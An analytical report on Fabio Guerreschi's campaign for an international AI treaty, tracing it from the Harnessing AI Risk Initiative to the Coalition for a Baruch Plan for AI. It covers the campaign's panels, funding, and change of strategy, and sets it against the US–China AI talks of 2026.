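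The programme, the Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* (2024), lists the same two questions for both panels, which were whether an intergovernmental constituent assembly could be a better way to make a treaty on AI and whether the Baruch Plan should be the main inspiration for its mandate. David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, moderated.

Six people spoke on the first panel, according to Guerreschi (2024), in *Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit was held along the G7 Summit in Italy*:

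- Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at the Carnegie Council
- Marco Landi, a former president of Apple
- Muhammadou Kah, The Gambia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva
- Robert Whitfield of the World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for democratic world institutions
- Sundeep Waslekar, president of the think tank Strategic Foresight Group
- Brando Benifei, one of the two members of the European Parliament who had steered the AI Act through it

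The second panel had five speakers:

- Fola Adeleke of the Global Center for AI Governance
- Nell Watson of the European Responsible AI Office
- Patrick Roberts, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation and former State Department adviser
- Jan Philipp Albrecht, president of the Heinrich Böll Foundation
- Jerome Glenn of The Millennium Project

Kay Firth-Butterfield, a former head of AI at the World Economic Forum, and Ansgar Koene of the accounting firm EY were on the programme but could not attend.

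This was a strong line-up for a volunteer-run organisation. Only five of the eleven panellists were advisers to the Association or signatories of the Open Call. Speaking there was not an endorsement, because London Futurists had announced in advance that the speakers would debate the "strengths and weaknesses" of the Initiative.

It is much less clear how that debate went, because Guerreschi's report gives the speakers' names and positions but not their arguments, and the Association published a transcript only of his own keynote. The panels had 90 minutes in total, which is about eight minutes for each speaker if none of the time went to discussion. The Association reported no joint statement from the event, so the panellists' participation is evidence that they were interested in the question, not that they agreed with Guerreschi's answer.

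Kah was the only serving ambassador on the programme. He was also an adviser to the Association and chaired a UN commission on science and technology, so his presence does not show that his government supported the plan. Identifying The Gambia as the "one small state" of the April post would be a guess.

Two of Guerreschi's arguments in the keynote bear on the campaign's difficulty in recruiting states. He accepted that the five permanent members of the Security Council might be essential to an AI treaty, but argued that their approval should come at the end, because a process that needed it at the start would never begin. He also returned to the International Criminal Court, saying that the World Federalist Movement and a small state like Trinidad and Tobago had started a coalition that grew to 1,600 NGOs and led to 124 states signing up.

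The International Criminal Court is a precedent for small states starting a treaty. However, Trinidad and Tobago had openly asked the UN General Assembly in 1989 to take up the idea of a court, and no government did anything comparable for the Initiative. The court also operates without the United States, China or Russia as members. It can still prosecute crimes committed in member countries, whereas a ban on dangerous AI would need both the United States and China to take part.

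### Staff and money

At the time of the April post, Guerreschi was the only full-time worker and was unpaid. The Trustless Computing Association's *Funding* (2024), from later that year, lists two full-time volunteers, Guerreschi and Marta Jastrzębska, and contributions from 32 advisers. By the turn of 2025, Guerreschi was again the only full-time worker.

The Association sought $80,000 for 2024 to cover basic operations, outreach and the logistics of the November summit. It sought $1.5 million over three years, and ideally $5 million, to involve NGOs from different geopolitical blocs. The planned funding for the Lab and the treaty organisation was $15 billion.

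A campaign can reasonably cost far less than the institution it proposes, but the Association was also trying to arrange that institution's financing. Investors in a project of this size would expect engineering plans, draft contracts and legal advice before committing money. Two volunteers and a panel of part-time advisers could not have produced these themselves or bought them with $80,000.

The Association's earlier income came from two EU technology programmes, a private donor and its spin-off company, TRUSTLESS.AI. Start-up accelerators in Berlin, Geneva and Virginia had also given it non-financial help. The Association wrote that it had received modest funding until 2023 and that its recent work was entirely voluntary, so the money seems to have run out at about the time it turned to AI.

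In the short term, the campaign hoped to fund itself through donations, early investment in the Lab and membership fees from states. It had no member states on record and no announced investors, so donations were the only realistic source. Around the start of 2025, Guerreschi appealed on the charitable funding site Manifund for enough to support one full-time person and about $400 a month for digital services. The page shows that the appeal raised nothing.

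## From the Initiative to the Coalition, and from smaller states to Washington

The relaunched campaign lasted ten weeks under its own name. The Open Call closed on 1 July 2024, and on 5 July Guerreschi announced the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI as the "new primary vehicle" for the Initiative's main aims and methods. At first the Coalition kept the plan to start with smaller states, but by the end of 2025 it had dropped it and was trying to reach President Trump.

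### How the Baruch Plan became the name

At first, the Baruch Plan was one of several comparisons. Guerreschi's October 2023 essay relied at least as much on the American constitutional convention. By the Pre-Summit in June 2024, he was asking whether the plan should be the main inspiration for the assembly's mandate.

Later that month, the Trustless Computing Association put the Baruch Plan in the title of an essay. The essay responded to the founding of Safe Superintelligence, a company that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had set up to build superintelligence. Guerreschi thought Sutskever well-intentioned but preferred the example of Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos and later drafted much of the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Guerreschi suggested that Sutskever and two other prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, write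 an equivalent report for AI with the help of political scientists.

The July announcement doesn't explain why the Coalition then took its name from the Baruch Plan. One likely reason is that people Guerreschi wanted to reach already knew the comparison. In a later appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good efficiently, he listed others who had made it independently, including Jack Clark of Anthropic in 2023 and Bengio in July 2024. He said that none of them belonged to the Coalition.

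The name "Baruch Plan" was an awkward fit for a campaign of smaller states, because the original proposal came from the only country that had the atomic bomb. The name suited the Coalition's later strategy much better.

Later pages give conflicting dates for the change. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI's *Partners* page dates the launch to 1 July 2024, the day the Open Call closed. In his Manifund appeal, Guerreschi dated the announcement to September 2024 and the launch to 18 December 2025. He may have chosen September because he presented the Coalition more fully that month. The launch year should be 2024, since the appeal calls Trump "President-Elect" and so must date from the winter of 2024–25, and Guerreschi wrote on LessWrong in January 2025 that the Coalition had launched "last December 18th". The Coalition had recently issued its own Open Call.

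### The founding partners

The April version of the campaign had listed no organisations as members. The Coalition began with six, the Association and five partners:

- The World Federalist Movement, represented by Robert Whitfield, who chaired its working group on AI
- PauseAI, a volunteer movement led by Joep Meindertsma that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems
- AItreaty.org, which Tolga Bilge founded to collect experts' signatures for a treaty
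- The International Congress for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence, co-led by Wendell Wallach
- The European Center for Peace and Development, an educational body associated with the UN-founded University for Peace

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI itself described the International Congress as dormant and AItreaty.org as not yet an NGO. Wallach also sat on the Association's board. The World Federalist Movement and PauseAI were more substantial gains, because the Movement had convened the NGO coalition behind the International Criminal Court and PauseAI had active volunteers in several countries.

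Both Guerreschi and PauseAI say that PauseAI joined the Coalition. PauseAI announced this in *CBPAI*, a notice to its supporters, and asked for volunteers to help set up the organisation. Most of the Coalition's website and social media accounts did not yet exist.

The partners did some of the work. Guerreschi listed thirteen people who had each given at least 20 hours by the turn of 2025. Their hours total 1,815, including 750 from Guerreschi and 130 from Meindertsma. Together they produced a 90-page case for the Coalition. Guerreschi also reported that the Coalition had grown from six NGOs to ten. In late 2026 it still had ten NGOs and no member states.

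### What the Coalition kept and changed

The Coalition kept the constituent assembly, the three agencies and the plan for a summit, now due in spring 2025. The Lab's budget rose from $15 billion to several hundred billion.

Powerful states also gained a larger role in the plan. The Association had earlier offered the superpowers extra votes only if they would not join otherwise. In January 2025, Guerreschi made greater influence for powerful states part of the design, citing "geopolitical realism". China, the United States and other powerful states would have more say in writing the treaty and a larger share of the wealth and power that came from AI.

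The order of the goals also changed. In the Manifund appeal, Guerreschi's first goal was to convince heads of state, "especially of China and the US", and his second was to gather a critical mass of other states. He planned to approach Xi Jinping, Trump and their advisers directly. The Coalition had therefore begun to turn towards the superpowers about a year before he announced a change of strategy.

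Guerreschi was not yet willing to leave the writing of the treaty to Washington and Beijing. On LessWrong, he gave two reasons why the world could not rely on them, even in the best case. The first was that outsiders could not judge the talks until the two governments published a finished text. The second, which he had also argued in 2023, was that states left out of the drafting would not obey the rules.

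### Courting the people around Trump

About a year later, Guerreschi told donors that the Coalition had completed "a major strategic pivot from broad state engagement to targeted influencer persuasion". It now hoped to reach about a dozen people who might persuade Trump to lead a treaty with Xi, including Vice President JD Vance, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Pope Leo XIV. If three or four of them agreed to work together, they would present the idea to Trump privately as the great achievement of his presidency. In its pitch, the Coalition emphasizes the coincidence that Baruch presented his plan on the day Trump was born.

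The main product of this strategy is a 356-page memo, which the Coalition published on 30 December 2025. It describes the interests, philosophy and AI predictions of more than fourteen people, along with the arguments most likely to persuade each of them. It also proposes ways to enforce a treaty without creating an authoritarian world government. Publishing the memo seems strange, because the people it profiles can read how the Coalition intends to persuade them.

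In October 2025 Guerreschi toured the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington. He had expected to make 15 to 20 contacts but counted more than 85, including 23 officials at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He also hand-delivered letters to staff at the three companies.

That autumn Guerreschi reported "working channels" to four of the twelve influencers the Coalition had identified, but no meeting with any of them. As with the ambassadors in Geneva, it is hard to tell how useful these contacts were, since a channel could be anything from a trusted adviser to an assistant who answers emails. For 2026 he set a target of five to eight substantive meetings with the influencers themselves.

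The Coalition had expected Trump and Xi to meet in April 2026 and treated that month as its best opportunity. Trump instead visited China in mid-May, and the Coalition published an open letter to him on 12 May, the day before the visit began.

It then planned a series of roundtables in Washington, hoping to attract officials from the State Department, the Commerce Department and the White House science office. According to Guerreschi, the first took place in September. He then replaced the series with private consultations on what a treaty led by the United States and China should contain. He attributed the change to what he had learned, but did not say what that was or name the participants.

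The new strategy has at least attracted some money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, gave $60,000 in February 2025, and Ryan Kidd, an individual grant-maker, gave $10,000 that October. Around June 2026, Guerreschi reported that the fund had awarded another $45,000, although he doesn't include it in his current total of $70,000. At the Coalition's stated spending of $7,500 a month, the three grants would last about fifteen months.

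The Coalition is seeking $30,000 to cover 90 days and about $800,000 for the following 18 months. It has one full-time director, a part-time chief operating officer and no office. These are very limited resources for a campaign to change a president's mind, though a few private conversations cost much less than the summit and the assembly would have.

### The case for starting with smaller states

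Guerreschi has argued both sides of who should move first, and his change of position was more than tactical.

His earlier position has a good argument for it besides the point about obedience. Smaller states can start without waiting for two rivals to trust each other, and a deal between Washington and Beijing might protect the two countries' lead in AI as much as everyone's safety. Other governments would then have reason to see the deal's safety rules as a way to keep them out.

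The International Criminal Court is the best precedent. After Trinidad and Tobago's request in 1989, smaller and middle-sized states worked with NGOs to advance the idea, and governments met in Rome in 1998 to settle the text of the court's statute. They adopted it without requiring unanimity, by 120 votes to 7 with 21 abstentions, over the objections of the United States and China. The statute took effect in 2002, once 60 states had ratified it.

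This is close to what the Initiative wanted, and it answers the objection that such a thing could never happen.

But the states that lost the vote stayed out. China never signed the statute. The United States signed in 2000 and announced in 2002 that it would not ratify. Russia signed but did not ratify, and withdrew its signature in 2016. The Rome conference could outvote a great power but could not make it join, and an AI assembly would be in the same position.

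The court also took thirteen years from Trinidad and Tobago's request to the statute's entry into force. In January 2025 Guerreschi cited scientists' warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years. If they are right, a process this slow would finish too late.

A more recent test is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026. The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), reported that six countries and ten companies had signed it. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

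The Initiative had argued that the most reluctant governments hold back everyone else. If so, a group without the two superpowers should have been able to agree on something stronger than the Paris Call. The Paris Call is not a fair test of a constituent assembly, since it is a declaration and the AI companies that signed it may have wanted mild terms. Still, the outcome suggests that Washington and Beijing are not the only governments unwilling to accept binding limits.

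### The case for starting with the superpowers

In his Effective Altruism Forum appeal, which appears to date from early 2026, Guerreschi argued the opposite, that even a perfect treaty signed by a hundred countries would achieve little without the United States and China, because those two could go on building the most dangerous systems. "It is all in the hands of two men", he wrote. He thought Xi unlikely to accept a treaty that others had led, and was sure that Trump would not. Because Xi had repeatedly called for global governance of AI, Guerreschi concluded that the outcome depended on Trump.

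This corrects a weakness in the Initiative, whose rule on joint entry gave neither superpower a reason to accept a charter that other countries had written. If national pride is the obstacle, as Guerreschi now believes, the treaty would become less attractive to them as smaller states settled more of its terms in advance.

The new strategy also requires less of its supporters at the start. Seven governments would have had to take a public risk on an untested institution, whereas a president can propose a treaty on his own authority, as Truman did.

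However, the Baruch Plan is also a warning against relying on a superpower. The United States proposed it at the height of its advantage, and it still failed. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of the plan, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe concluded that such radical schemes can win wide support, even among sceptics, but that the support can be weak or cynical. The same may be true of the sympathetic advisers the campaign counts. A president might endorse the idea of a treaty and then attach conditions that China was bound to reject. Under the US Constitution, a formal treaty also needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so persuading Trump would not be enough.

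Guerreschi has not really answered his own objections of January 2025 either. The appeal promises "a more effective treaty-making model" but does not mention the constituent assembly or explain why the rest of the world would obey rules written by two governments. A plausible compromise is for the United States and China to agree on a few essential limits and then let other states change the text. Both would have to accept this in advance, and they have usually resisted conditions of that sort.

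### US–China talks in 2026

Washington and Beijing have started talking about AI again, though not about anything close to a Baruch Plan. According to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to set up an official dialogue on AI, which promised to end a two-year freeze.

Policy experts in Washington had modest hopes for the US-China talks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wanted the two countries to exchange technical practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks, without arms-control-style negotiations and with export controls off the agenda. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, favored a more ambitious agenda and urged the two governments to discuss the risk of humans losing control of the most advanced models,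 but it warned in September against expecting a treaty.

Xi made a state visit to the United States that month. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, reported that the two sides had agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reported the channel agreement. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI. It covered remarks by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen. It is unclear whether the November round took place.

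At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for humans to keep control of the technology, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. But he rejected international regulation that might stifle it, as Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reported. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches.

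Guerreschi was therefore right that Trump is an obstacle, at least in public, but may have underestimated how large an obstacle. The Coalition wants a powerful global authority over AI, which Trump says he opposes. Persuading him that AI is dangerous would not be enough to change his position, because he already accepts that it carries some risk.

The two governments may have agreed on one limit on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Bessent as saying that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. Xinhua's report of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but not this agreement. Without a published text, outsiders cannot tell exactly what the two leaders accepted. Guerreschi objected to leaving the matter to them for this reason.

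Competition has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent said afterwards that American companies needed to keep their lead. There is no sign that the Coalition influenced any of these talks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
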